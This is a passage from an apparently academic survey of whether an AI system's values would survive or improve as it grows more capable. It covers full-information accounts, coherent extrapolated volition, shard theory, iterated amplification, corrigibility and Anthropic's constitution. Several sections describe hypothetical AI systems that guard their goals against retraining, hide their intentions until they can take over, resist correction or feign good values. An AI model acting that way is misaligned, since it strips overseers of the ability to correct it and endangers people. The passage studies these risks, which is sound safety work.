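Some of these arguments would lead to changes that many people would welcome. One is that people favour their own species because of a tribal tendency that evolved for other reasons. Dale and Saad imagine developers training an AI system to accept this argument. The system might then apply the same reasoning to everything else that comes from tribal tendencies, including the special importance people give to friends and family, which may be justified.

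A system could change its values in this way even if the argument that persuaded it was unsound. If it first encountered such arguments after testing had ended, values that had passed every test might not last. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the arguments from the training data, because an intelligent system could probably reconstruct them. It might also notice that they were missing, infer that someone had hidden them because they would justify a change in its values, and change its values for that reason.

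Openness to argument therefore makes an agent's values less stable, but the changes are improvements only if the agent can tell good arguments from bad ones. In mathematics it can check its conclusions with a proof, and in engineering it can test whether a bridge holds. It is much less clear how an agent could discover that it had wrongly stopped caring about its friends.

### Petersen's argument from learned goals

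In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that a superintelligent system might have to become ethical to work out what its own goal is. He tries to rely mostly on claims that Bostrom accepts.

He begins with the difficulty of writing a goal in code. Even a simple-sounding goal like "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because the system has turned all the paper and people into more clips. Programmers cannot settle every such question in advance, so the system has to learn its terminal goal.

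It is unclear whether anything can learn a terminal goal. If a system changes its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen, who calls this Hume's dilemma, answers that coherence can guide the change without being a goal itself. Scrooge, for example, comes to value good company more than money. Even if he always wanted happiness and has only found a better way to get it, "happiness" was too vague to guide him. He had to work out what he wanted and how to get it at the same time, by looking for a way of life in which his beliefs and desires fitted together.

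Bostrom discusses an AI design that learns in a similar way. The system considers many possible utility functions and weights each by how likely it is to be the right one:

score of an outcome = Σ P(utility function i is right) × Uᵢ(outcome)

Suppose the system is choosing between making 100 paperclips that nobody can use and 40 that people can. One possible utility function counts all clips, and the other counts only usable ones. If the system gives the second function a probability of 70%, the useless clips score 0.3 × 100 = 30 and the usable ones score 40 under either function, so it makes the usable ones. If the probability were only 50%, the useless clips would score higher, 50 to 40. These figures are the author's own, and they illustrate that the system's choice depends heavily on what it treats as evidence about its goal.

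Petersen then argues that an agent's goals must also be coherent over time. He borrows Street's character Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. To save a little on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen argues that Hortense in effect changes her goals twice a week, so by Bostrom's account of goal preservation she is not a good planner.

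The boundaries between software agents are also unclear, because a program can copy itself, merge with other programs or swap memories with them. Bostrom therefore suggests identifying such agents by the goals they keep over time. He calls a series of agents with a continuous goal a teleological thread. A system would then see little difference between a future version of itself and a separate descendant pursuing the same goal.

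Petersen adds that the same reasoning applies to the system's designers. They aimed it at their goals, just as it aims its successors at its own, so what they wanted is evidence about what its goal is. It can work out why people want paperclips and will therefore make useful ones. If the designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on her first boss at an office supply shop, the system can also consider the people whose goals shaped hers. Eventually it has to fit everyone's goals into one coherent whole, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

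He gives the conclusion only about a 30% chance of being true, because it depends on so many separate claims. Six independent claims that were each 82% likely, for instance, would all be true about 30% of the time. He also admits an exception, since engineers might be able to specify one exact clip, of a certain alloy, shape and size. A system with that goal would have nothing to learn, and people would still be in serious danger.

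The backward step seems the weakest. An agent has a reason to make its successors share its goals, but that gives it no reason to adopt the goals of whoever made it. A woman may know why her parents raised her to take over their bakery and still become a geologist. Petersen could answer that she already knows what she wants, whereas his system is still working out its goal and needs evidence about it. This is a good answer for a system that treats its designers' intentions as such evidence. But a system with a mixture of drives from training might treat those intentions only as an explanation of how it got the drives.

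Coherence alone cannot fill this gap. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who aims to cause as much suffering as possible.

### What a better-informed self would want

Someone who doubts that independent moral truths exist can still say that some changes in preference are improvements. Full-information accounts define a person's good by what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. The standard comes from the person herself, so it can differ between people.

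Richard Brandt gave an early version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid reflection on the relevant facts, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. For example, a man who has feared all dogs since one bit him when he was four might lose the fear if he thought often and clearly about how rarely dogs bite. His love of the sea would probably survive similar reflection on facts about the sea.

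In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what is good for a person is what their fully informed self would want for their actual self. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse, while clear fluids would help. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so that is what is good for him. Railton asks what the informed self would want for the actual one because the two have different needs. A woman who knew everything would have no use for an encyclopedia, but she might well want her ignorant self to read one.

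These accounts explain how a preference can be mistaken without appealing to moral facts that exist independently of people. They also explain why such mistakes tend to disappear as a person becomes more intelligent, since she comes closer to being her informed self. But they cover only what is good for the person who has the preference. If a torturer has no false beliefs about his victims and simply enjoys their pain, full information might not change his enjoyment. Railton gives a separate account of what is morally right, which considers everyone's interests.

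If these accounts are right, an AI system that became better informed would get better at finding what was good for itself by its own standards, but this would not necessarily benefit anyone else.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky applied the same idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You want the diamond and guess that it is in box A, so you decide to take A. But the diamond is in box B, so in a sense you want B, and Yudkowsky calls what you want in this sense your volition.

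Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as roughly what people would agree in wanting "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were ...". The phrase "more the people we wished we were" brings in second-order preferences. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of a sociopath who reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. Extrapolation would make him kinder, but it might turn a sociopath without that wish into a more effective sociopath.

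Yudkowsky meant this as a goal for developers to give an AI system, not as a prediction that a system would develop good values by itself. The values he hoped would improve were human ones, and the AI system would estimate the result and act on it.

He proposed three measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted. The examples in the table are the author's own.

| Measure | What it measures | Example |
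|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | With more knowledge a woman might want to be a nun, a surgeon or a poet, and none of these is much more likely than the others |
| Muddle | How far the extrapolated wishes contradict one another | She would want to leave her home town and want to stay, and would regret either choice |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now | She would want something that makes no sense to her today, however patiently someone explained it |

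People's extrapolated wishes can be far from their present ones even when the extrapolation is sound. A medieval peasant might find many modern wishes incomprehensible. But people can't check a result that is so far from their present wishes, so they have to trust the method. Yudkowsky wanted the system to act only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed, with little spread (unpredictability) or muddle (self-contradiction), and where few others strongly objected.

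Muehlhauser and Helm see several advantages in extrapolating people's values. It would leave room for moral progress, whereas an AI system that took its goals from people's present values would fix those values in place, including any mistakes. Extrapolation might also remove contradictions within each person's values and reduce disagreements between people. In their example, one man wants to worship Jesus and another wants to worship Allah, and their wishes become more similar after both learn that neither exists.

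That example works because, as they describe it, both men have made a factual mistake. Carlsmith's two kinds of utilitarian could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an empty universe is better than a full one. Muehlhauser and Helm list convergence as an open question, along with whose values to extrapolate, which method to use, and whether a computer could do the extrapolation without causing unacceptable harm. They consider the phrase about growing up farther together especially open to challenge.

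### Whether one mind can compare every life

A fully informed self has to know what different lives would be like to choose between them. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that perhaps no single mind could know all of this.

Facts and statistics do not seem to be enough for the informed self to compare lives. A man who has never had children can read everything about parenthood and still not know what it would be like for him. So the informed self would apparently have to experience each life it is comparing. But each experience changes how the next one feels. Someone who has lived in New York and knows what the rest of the world offers can't then find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never known anything else, because the farmer's ignorance is part of what his life is like.

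Sobel considers a way around this. The informed self could live one life, forget it, live the next, and get all its memories back at the end. It would then have to compare the lives from some point of view, but each life brought its own way of judging what matters. The farmer would think the New Yorker's life empty, the New Yorker would think the farmer's narrow, and restoring both sets of memories would not settle who is right. The shock of recovering thousands of lives at once might also drive the informed self mad. Or, after such a rich existence, it might see ordinary human life much as people see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that its ordinary self would be better off dead.

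Connie Rosati raised a related problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). How a person responds to information depends on her character. A timid woman and a bold one could learn the same facts about mountaineering and want different things. A mind able to appreciate every possible life would have to lack many of the traits that make a person who she is, so it is unclear why its preferences should determine what is good for her.

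A superintelligent system would have far more memory than a person and would probably not go mad from remembering too much. It might also model the farmer's life without living it. More intelligence therefore helps with some of Sobel's problems, but it does not provide a neutral point of view from which to compare the farmer's judgment with the New Yorker's.

These objections are strongest against a theory that needs an exact answer about what is good for someone. A person can choose between two jobs without comparing every possible life. She only needs to know somewhat more than she does now, and it seems reasonable for her to trust a version of herself who has tried both jobs for a year. The objections become more serious the more the version giving the advice differs from her.

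### The Russian nobleman

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit tells the story of a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be cancelled only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later he has changed his mind and asks for her consent.

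Parfit uses the case to discuss promises and personal identity. The wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the middle-aged man asking her to break it can't release her from it. The case also bears on whether an agent should defer to its later self just because that self is older and knows more.

It matters why he changed his mind. Suppose he has studied earlier land reforms and found that peasants who received land without tools or credit often starved. He could have explained this to his younger self, who wanted the peasants to live better and would probably have agreed to change the plan. The younger man's own values then support cancelling the document. Suppose instead that he has grown used to luxury. The younger man predicted this and called it corruption, and the older man has learned nothing that rebuts the charge.

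The hardest case lies between these two. The older man has read widely and thought carefully, and he now believes that equality matters less than preserving a way of life that took centuries to build. He has no false beliefs, and he regards his earlier socialism as a phase that clever young men go through. The same arguments would not have persuaded his younger self. The older man knows more, but the younger man could reply that a large income has made certain arguments easier to believe.

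A full-information account doesn't obviously settle the matter. On this account, the wife should ask what her husband would want if he were fully informed, but she could start from the man at twenty-five or at forty-five. Her choice wouldn't matter if full information led him to the same preferences from either age. Otherwise, she has to decide which to start from, and no further fact about the estates can settle that.

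In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for an agent is whatever it would value after some ideal process of reflection. There are many such processes, and he sees no reason to expect them all to give the same answer. An agent might read the same books in a different order, talk to different people, or modify its own mind at different stages. If the results differ, the agent has to choose which of its possible selves to follow, and some might be so enlarged and strange that it would not want to follow them.

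The nobleman's case can show how the order of experiences matters, using invented figures. His concern for the peasants starts at 4, and he will give the land away only if it ends up stronger than his attachment to the estate, which is 12. Working in the village for a year adds 3 to his concern. Reading a philosophy book that teaches him to take his sympathies more seriously doubles his concern at the time.

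- If he works in the village first, his concern rises to 7, and the book doubles it to 14. He gives the land away.
- If he reads the book first, his concern rises to 8, and the year in the village brings it to 11. He keeps the land.

Both versions of him have had the same experiences and read the same book, so neither is better informed. He could try to settle it with a second-order preference, such as a wish to understand people before he theorises about them, but he might have acquired that wish in the village.

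This doesn't make every outcome equally good. In both versions he cares far more about the peasants than he did at first, and someone who valued that could call both an improvement. But Carlsmith's objection counts heavily against the idea that reflection reveals a single answer that was there all along. An agent has to make some choices as it reflects, and a more intelligent agent would presumably have to make them too.

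### Whether intelligent agents would become kind

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute any moral growth in people to second-order preferences that an AI system would probably lack. If Anyone Builds It describes such growth as a contingent fact about humans, not a law of computer science.

This reply fits the full-information accounts well, since their standard also comes from whoever is reflecting. It does not answer a moral realist who thinks some wishes are simply correct. But the realist still has to show that knowing which wishes are correct would change what a system wants.

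Another reason for optimism is that intelligent agents have to live with one another. The blogger nostalgebraist, whom Byrnes quotes, says he can perhaps imagine a world of superhuman geniuses that each pursue some inane goal, but not one where they all fail to notice that constantly betraying one another leaves them all worse off.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that they would notice, but thinks, much as Soares does, that they would learn to cooperate without becoming kind. Companies already do this. They generally don't care about one another's profits for their own sake, but they often work together, relying on contracts, audits, money held by third parties and concern for their reputations. Byrnes concedes that real concern for one another has advantages, since partners who have it don't need lawyers whenever something changes. But agents can get stuck in an arrangement that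 is worse for all of them if none can safely leave first. He also expects advanced AI systems to find good substitutes for concern, such as two systems jointly designing a successor that both trust with their resources.

A small calculation, not taken from Byrnes, shows where cooperation and kindness come apart. Suppose that an honest deal with a partner is worth 2 to an agent, while cheating is worth 5 but ends the relationship. If the chance of another deal after each one is p, staying honest is worth

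2 + 2p + 2p² + ... = 2/(1 − p)

This is more than 5 whenever p is above 0.6. An agent with no concern for its partner will therefore be honest while it expects enough future deals, and will cheat once it doesn't. An agent that cares enough about its partner will be honest even when p is 0. Both are honest while p is high, so nobody can tell from their behaviour which one cares.

People and AI systems might start with a high value of p, because each has things the other needs. A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that this could end. A small agent in a large world always has to allow for rivals it hasn't met yet. An agent that could act everywhere on Earth and had removed its rivals would no longer have to, and could do whatever it wanted.

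Byrnes also points to highly intelligent people who feel little or no compassion. He has known two sociopaths well, one of whom became head of research at a major university. He calls such people close to a proof that great ability does not require kindness. He adds, though he is unsure of his source, that attempts to persuade sociopaths to be kind because it is right have mostly taught them to manipulate people better. The examples do seem to show that people can be unusually competent without being kind, but a realist could reply that no human is intelligent enough to be a fair test.

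Byrnes says that if nothing in particular about an AI system's code or training would lead it to value kindness for its own sake, people should strongly expect it not to. He does not find it credible that kindness would appear by pure coincidence or that a system would simply reason its way to it. But he calls the condition "a very big 'if'", because something about the training might well lead a system to value kindness. He works mainly on possible future systems that would learn more as human brains do, and he expects no kindness from them by default. Carlsmith argues that human writing shapes the goals of language models, which are a different kind of system, so both could be right.

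The two writers disagree more deeply about what it means to defend one's values if no moral truth supports them. Nostalgebraist compares people who fear AI takeover to a soldier who knows he would fight for the other side if he had been born there, but goes off to kill for his own side anyway. By his own account, such a soldier has no argument that should persuade the enemy. Byrnes accepts the comparison. He grants that he would value suffering if he had been born a sadist, but he wasn't, so he opposes it, and he sees no reason to want to give up the things he cares about most.

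On Byrnes's view, then, an AI system that came to see human kindness as foolish would not be making a mistake that more intelligence could fix. People could still say its values had become worse, but they would be judging by human values rather than the system's.

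## The view that good values can survive growth

Byrnes expects an AI system to be kind only if something in its code or training leads it to value kindness. On the fifth view, a system given good values could keep them while becoming far more capable. People who hold this view disagree about what would preserve those values. Shard theorists rely on the system's own planning, and Christiano relies on a chain of increasingly capable systems that each accept correction. The AI company Anthropic relies partly on explaining its reasons to the model it trains.

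### A coalition of values

Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), in the essay series *Shard Theory*, describe an agent as a coalition of values that it learned from reward. Each value, or shard, influences the agent mainly in situations like those in which it earned reward. For example, a woman may want pretzels only when she walks past an open bag, while her love for her daughter affects most of what she does. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Quintin Pope discussed whether superhuman AI might have a similar mixture of desires instead of ruthlessly pursuing one consistent goal. The theory relies heavily on similarities between AI training and the way a person learns over a lifetime.

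In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, one of the essays in the series, Alex Turner describes how developers might build a superintelligent system that wants to make diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. He wanted to know only whether developers could choose what the system ended up caring about, so he counts the story as a success even though the system kills everyone.

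The developers begin with a network that has learned a lot about the world, including what a diamond is. They reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. Turner argues that the easiest way for training to produce this behaviour is to connect the network's concept of a diamond to its decision to approach. The developers then set harder tasks, such as simulated chess games and mazes, and put a diamond at the end of each. As the system learns to plan, its preference for diamonds becomes part of its planning in almost every situation. It also acquires weaker values, such as a liking for games and human approval, and a fairly strong desire for power.

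Eventually the system understands its training well enough to predict that further training could weaken its wish for diamonds. That would mean fewer diamonds, so it takes precautions, such as testing each update on a copy of itself and going back to an earlier version if its values start to shift. Turner thinks it would be better at this than human developers, because it could read its own weights and its successors would be modified versions of itself.

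This is the argument for goal preservation applied to a coalition of values. Those values can still conflict. For example, the system might go to look at a nearby diamond and miss its only chance to collect 100 distant ones. Collecting the distant ones first and looking at the nearby one afterwards would be better by both values. Turner expects the system to remove such conflicts by settling on a policy that does better by all its main values, and to end up with a single stable utility function that gives some weight to each strong value.

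### Values that are inactive during planning

A value keeps its share of influence only if it affects the agent's decisions about changing itself. Turner doesn't know how developers can connect a value to the agent's understanding of itself well enough that the other values don't lead the agent to remove it, and he lists this as an open question. He thinks the answer will probably require a better theory of how values form.

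A value can be strong in everyday behaviour and still have little effect on such decisions. The woman who craves pretzels might sign up for hypnosis to cure the craving. She decides at home, with no pretzels in sight, so the craving does little to deter her.

An AI system's kindness could disappear in the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its kindness has a strength of 6 when it is talking to someone but only 1 when it is editing its own code, while its drive to finish tasks always has a strength of 3. The system would put the person before the task in every test with a person present, but it might still approve a change to its code that removed its kindness and made it faster.

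Developers could try to prevent this by training the system to be kind in situations that require long-term plans, including plans about itself. Once the system values kindness for its own sake, the argument for goal preservation applies to kindness too. The risk is greatest after the system has learned to be kind but before it recognises kindness as something it wants to keep. Soares's argument that reflection would destroy kindness is most convincing for this period. In Turner's story, by contrast, the wish for diamonds is already dominant when the system begins to reflect.

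Training could also produce a slightly different value, such as a liking for glittering things. Or a system that believed it was a robot might discover that it runs on a server farm, and would then have to work out what being near a diamond means for it. Turner accepts that the story would be harder to tell about human values. Developers can easily check whether a robot has approached a diamond, but if they try to reward kindness, they will sometimes reward flattery. He says he invented many of the details and expects many to be wrong, so the story shows at most that a value could survive in this way.

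The same mechanism would protect a bad value. Turner's system hides its intentions until it can take over, so developers who had given it the wrong goal would get no chance to correct it. Christiano wants to build systems that would help developers correct such mistakes.

### Building a stronger system from a weaker one

Arbital's *Approval directed agents* calls the AI system Arthur and the person who oversees it Hugh. Arthur takes whichever action it expects Hugh to rate most highly. Iterated amplification would turn a weak Arthur into a strong one as follows:

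1. Developers train Arthur to answer small questions in ways that Hugh approves of.
2. Hugh takes a question that is too hard for him, such as whether a city should build a bridge. He divides it into smaller questions about traffic, costs and so on, gives each to a copy of Arthur, and combines the answers. Hugh and the copies can do more together than Hugh can alone, which is the amplification.
3. The developers train a new Arthur to give, quickly and by itself, the answers that the whole team would have given.
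4. Hugh repeats the process with copies of the new Arthur, which can answer larger parts of a question.

Arthur can also advise Hugh on how to oversee the next version, or oversee it directly.

Values can shift at two points. First, Hugh may combine individually harmless answers into a plan he would hate if he understood it. Second, when the developers train the new Arthur, it learns only an approximation of what the team would do.

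In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano explains why he is still optimistic. A corrigible system, in his broad sense, helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He does not think developers would need a special mechanism for this. For example, if a user wants the system to switch off when he presses a button, a system that serves his present wishes will switch off. Omohundro treated an agent with preferences about its own utility function as an odd exception to goal preservation, but Christiano suspects that powerful AI systems will typically have such preferences.

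Arthur would not need to know Hugh very well to predict that Hugh doesn't want Arthur to lie to him. Christiano also thinks it is easier to recognise that a plan would mislead someone than to invent such a plan. As Arthur becomes more intelligent, its predictions about Hugh should improve.

Christiano extends the argument to successors. Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, so any mistake about what people want would pass down the chain. A corrigible agent would instead try to build successors that share Hugh's preferences. It may be wrong about what those are, but it knows that Hugh would want the error fixed. Christiano compares such a chain of systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam, as in the usual picture.

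This works only if Arthur accepts correction because Hugh wants it to. If Arthur had long-term goals like Hugh's and accepted correction only as a way to achieve them, a slight difference between their goals would give it a reason to resist. Christiano calls his account simplified and not at all formal. He also acknowledges that a system that learned to be corrigible might stop being corrigible in an unfamiliar situation.

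### Small losses over many steps

Suppose each new system keeps 99% of the previous system's good values. After n steps, the share remaining is 0.99ⁿ, or about 90% after ten steps and 37% after 100. Nobody knows how to measure a share of someone's values, but the calculation shows that a long chain of systems could lose most of the original good values even if every step were nearly perfect.

Correction could change this. Suppose that after each step, Hugh and the system restore a fraction c of everything the chain has lost so far. If L is the share lost before a step, the share lost after it is

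new L = (1 − c) × (0.01 + 0.99L)

| Fraction of the loss restored at each step | Values kept after 100 steps | Values kept in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% | 99% |

Restoring a tenth of the accumulated loss at each step is enough to keep 92% of the original values indefinitely. But Hugh needs something to compare each new system with. He could use his own values, but by the fiftieth step those might have shifted too, and he might depend on the systems themselves for most of what he knows about them.

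He also has to be able to detect the losses. Suppose no test reveals a fifth of the loss at each step, or 0.2% of the values. Even if he corrected all the other losses, 82% of the original values would remain after 100 steps and 14% after 1,000.

Each system also has to keep accepting correction. Christiano thinks of losing this willingness as an event that either happens or doesn't. If the risk is 1% at each step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is again 37%, and a 90% chance would require a risk of about 0.1% per step. But he also expects corrigible systems to help make their successors more corrigible, so the risk might fall along the way. If it started at 1% and halved at every step, the total risk would be about 2%, however long the chain. The outcome therefore depends much more on whether correction improves along the chain than on how well the first few steps go.

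### When tests stop finding faults

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that correcting an AI would stop improving it too early. It compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, although the ship will have to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. She fixes the leaks she finds in the lake tests, but when the tests reveal no more problems, she still doesn't know whether the ship would survive the storm. She has to work that out from a theory of waves and materials, and AI developers have no comparable theory of how training affects behaviour in situations very different from training.

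An AI system's values come under the most strain after it has helped to run perhaps ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its motives. Developers can train away any bad behaviour they have seen, but this may only teach the system to pass their tests. The system could warn them about flaws it notices in itself, but like the developers, it would mostly be guessing about what it will want later.

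The essay gives several human examples of flaws that would stay hidden. In one, a person behaves well because she imagines what a mentor would say, but she does this only when she thinks the mentor knows more than she does. As she learns, she consults the imagined mentor less and eventually stops. People who knew her as a student would have seen nothing wrong.

The essay concludes that this route is nearly certain to fail. It bases this conclusion on attempts to imagine flaws that tests would miss, and acknowledges that this method could make the risk look larger than it is. The ship analogy shows that passing every available test does not rule out flaws. It is weaker evidence that the remaining flaws would be serious, because the ship might happen to be strong enough.

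Researchers have not settled this by experiment. Christiano came to think it was usually better to work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows, because he expected the main difficulties to be similar and the aim to be clearer. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026) treats iterated amplification mainly as work from the 2010s. It separates the idea of an agent that seeks its overseer's approval from the training procedure, which its author never expected to work very well. Max Harms proposes training systems to have corrigibility as their only goal. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had been done on his proposal, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers.

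### Values that a model agrees with

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a long document published in January 2026 about the values it hopes they will have. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections. The company uses "good values" to mean real care for others combined with the practical wisdom to act on it well, rather than a fixed list of correct answers. The document includes a few strict rules but explains them, because Anthropic wants Claude to understand the reasons and ideally to agree.

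Claude's constitution argues that training Claude on a narrow rule could affect its wider behavior. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when a user talked about emotions, even when this did the user no good, Claude might conclude that it is the sort of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and then behave that way elsewhere. When Anthropic announced the document, it said that giving reasons should make training more likely to produce good values.

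Understanding the reasons behind a rule might also help a model's values survive reflection. A model that knows only that it must recommend professional help has no reason to keep doing so once it questions the rule. But if it recommends help because it cares about the user, it can drop the rule when following it would hurt them, and still care about them.

Anthropic showed four of its models the full text of its constitution for Claude and asked each model 25 times whether it endorsed the document. An unofficial guide, also called *Claude's Constitution*, summarises the experiment.

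| Model | Answers that endorsed the document |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | All 25, each with "yes" in the first sentence |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Consistently, after working through tensions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% |

Differences between the models don't establish that more capable models agree more, because Anthropic also trained them differently. A model that has learned from a document might also endorse it whatever it contained, which the guide calls the circularity problem. A better test would be whether a model trained on a worse document rejected parts of it, and whether the same model still agreed after becoming more capable.

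Besides seeking Claude's agreement, Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, even when Claude is confident that its other values require doing so. According to a passage quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the reason is that Anthropic worries its attempts to give Claude good enough values will fail.

These two safeguards could conflict. Suppose a later model reflects carefully and concludes that human oversight does more harm than good. Its values would then give it a reason to resist correction, but Anthropic wants it to accept correction anyway. The company argues that a good person in Claude's position would accept it while people still have no reliable way to check an AI system's values. This argument may persuade the model. If it doesn't, safety depends on a disposition the model no longer endorses, and under this report's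 definition, an agent may discard such a preference. Anthropic also believes that parts of its current thinking will likely look misguided later, and perhaps even deeply wrong, so a model that kept today's values perfectly would also keep any mistakes in them.

### Whether imperfect values could be enough

If a system's values had to be exactly right, even small losses would be disastrous. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that whether they have to be exactly right depends on what people want the system to do. If people wanted to let it reshape the world without further correction, its values might well have to be exactly right, and he doubts that current methods can achieve that. But a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power could be safe even if its values were somewhat wrong.

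His example is a system that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. People differ in this way too. Bob and Sally might disagree about whether staying silent in some far-fetched situation is dishonest, yet you could still trust both of them with your savings. Similarly, the system would be dangerous only if schmonesty differed from honesty in a case where lying would help it take power.

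Carlsmith also thinks that errors matter less in a rule for rejecting actions than in a goal to maximise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system is choosing among 1,000 plans and misjudges one. If it picks the plan with the highest score and has mistakenly given that score to a terrible plan, it will pick the terrible plan. If it instead rejects the plans it judges dishonest and chooses at random among the rest, a dishonest plan that it wrongly passes has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked.

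A capable system would not choose at random, though. If it wants to make money and dishonest plans make more, a dishonest plan that has not been ruled out may be the most profitable one left, and the system will choose it. Carlsmith considers this one of the two biggest problems for his proposal. It is most serious for a system with many ways to take power, because blocking some of them leaves plenty of others.

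The other question is how much weight the system should give its rules. The system will lie when it has enough to gain if honesty has too little weight. If honesty has too much, the system might become obsessed with avoiding anything that could count as a lie, and be of little use. Even a system that never lied might build a successor that did. Carlsmith replies that a well-trained system should also refuse to build such a successor, and that developers who can get it to accept being shut down can plausibly get it to do this too.

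A more intelligent system might also decide that its rules make no sense. Someone who refuses to lie today, even though this will lead her to tell five lies next week, is not minimising lies or maximising anything else that stays constant over time. Carlsmith doubts that this would lead a system to give up its rules, because its preferences can be perfectly consistent at each moment and it might lose little by changing its aims over time. He says people usually gain more from extra energy or charm than from making their preferences perfectly consistent. But he agrees that a system that wanted money would face real pressure to drop a rule against breaking the law, since it would have to forgo money whenever crime was profitable. One commenter on his essay thinks that people keep such rules because they care about what sort of person they are, but expects an AI system to learn its rules only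 as an outer layer around goals that favour breaking them.

Carlsmith also suggests that developers could reduce the risk by increasing a system's intelligence only while it has no opportunity to seize power, then testing and training it at its new level before giving it more freedom. The developers could repair its values after each increase, so the values would not have to survive growth unaided. They would still have to hold when the system got its first real opportunity to seize power. He hopes this will work for systems of intermediate ability, which could then help with safety research. But he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that have strange drives and are more intelligent than people to turn down power.

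### Having a concept of goodness and acting on it

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a system's concept of goodness would protect anyone. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another part of their book's online supplement, they discuss *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to write flawed code and found that the models also declared themselves to be Nazis. Good behaviour in one area might likewise lead to good behaviour in others, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as slightly encouraging news about weak systems.

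Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons why a model's concept of goodness would not make a superintelligent system safe. The first is that the concept is probably slightly wrong. For example, it might put too much weight on agreeing with most people and too little on discovering awkward truths. The second is that a system can have a concept without pursuing it. ChatGPT will explain that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, but has then gone on to encourage them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a model's good behaviour to a mask, and think that what matters is whatever leads the model to put on one mask rather than another. They add that nobody knows how to make a system pursue only one particular concept as it becomes more intelligent.

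Carlsmith's argument is a good reply to their first reason. A slightly wrong concept of goodness could be disastrous if it were the only goal of a system with unlimited power, but a system might still use the same concept to reliably classify killing everyone as wrong.

It also partly answers the second. A system can be safe without being motivated by goodness alone, just as an ambitious, vain surgeon can be relied on not to murder her patients. Her unwillingness to kill them only has to outweigh whatever she might gain from it. Developers can collect some evidence about this by putting a model in unfamiliar situations where it could gain by behaving badly, and Carlsmith thinks the results with present models have been fairly encouraging.

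But those models did not have a real opportunity to take over the world, and a system that was only pretending to have good values would behave just as well until it had one. The surgeon has also had years to reconsider her refusal to kill and has kept it. To find out whether a model's refusal would also last, developers would have to let it examine and revise its own values, and then check whether it still turned down power.

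## What human development shows

The five views draw on many human examples, including the surgeon who has kept her refusal to kill, Ngo's utilitarian, the people who came to oppose slavery within their own lifetimes, and those who trace their philosophy to one childhood thought. Such examples usually involve several kinds of change at once. The woman who wanted stickers at seven and beats her business rivals at thirty-five has grown older, gone to school, thought about her life and become better at reasoning. Any of these could have changed what she wants.

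Between 25 and 70, most people learn a great deal but get slower at solving unfamiliar puzzles, so growing older is not the same as becoming more intelligent. Education is harder to separate from intelligence because it raises IQ scores. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling adds one to five IQ points.

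### How much values change with age

Most long-term studies of values use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. People rate how important ten basic values are to them. Schwartz groups the values into self-transcendence (care for other people and nature), self-enhancement (success and power), conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and openness to change (independence and excitement). The ratings can't separate terminal values, which people hold for their own sake, from instrumental ones, which they hold as a means to something else.

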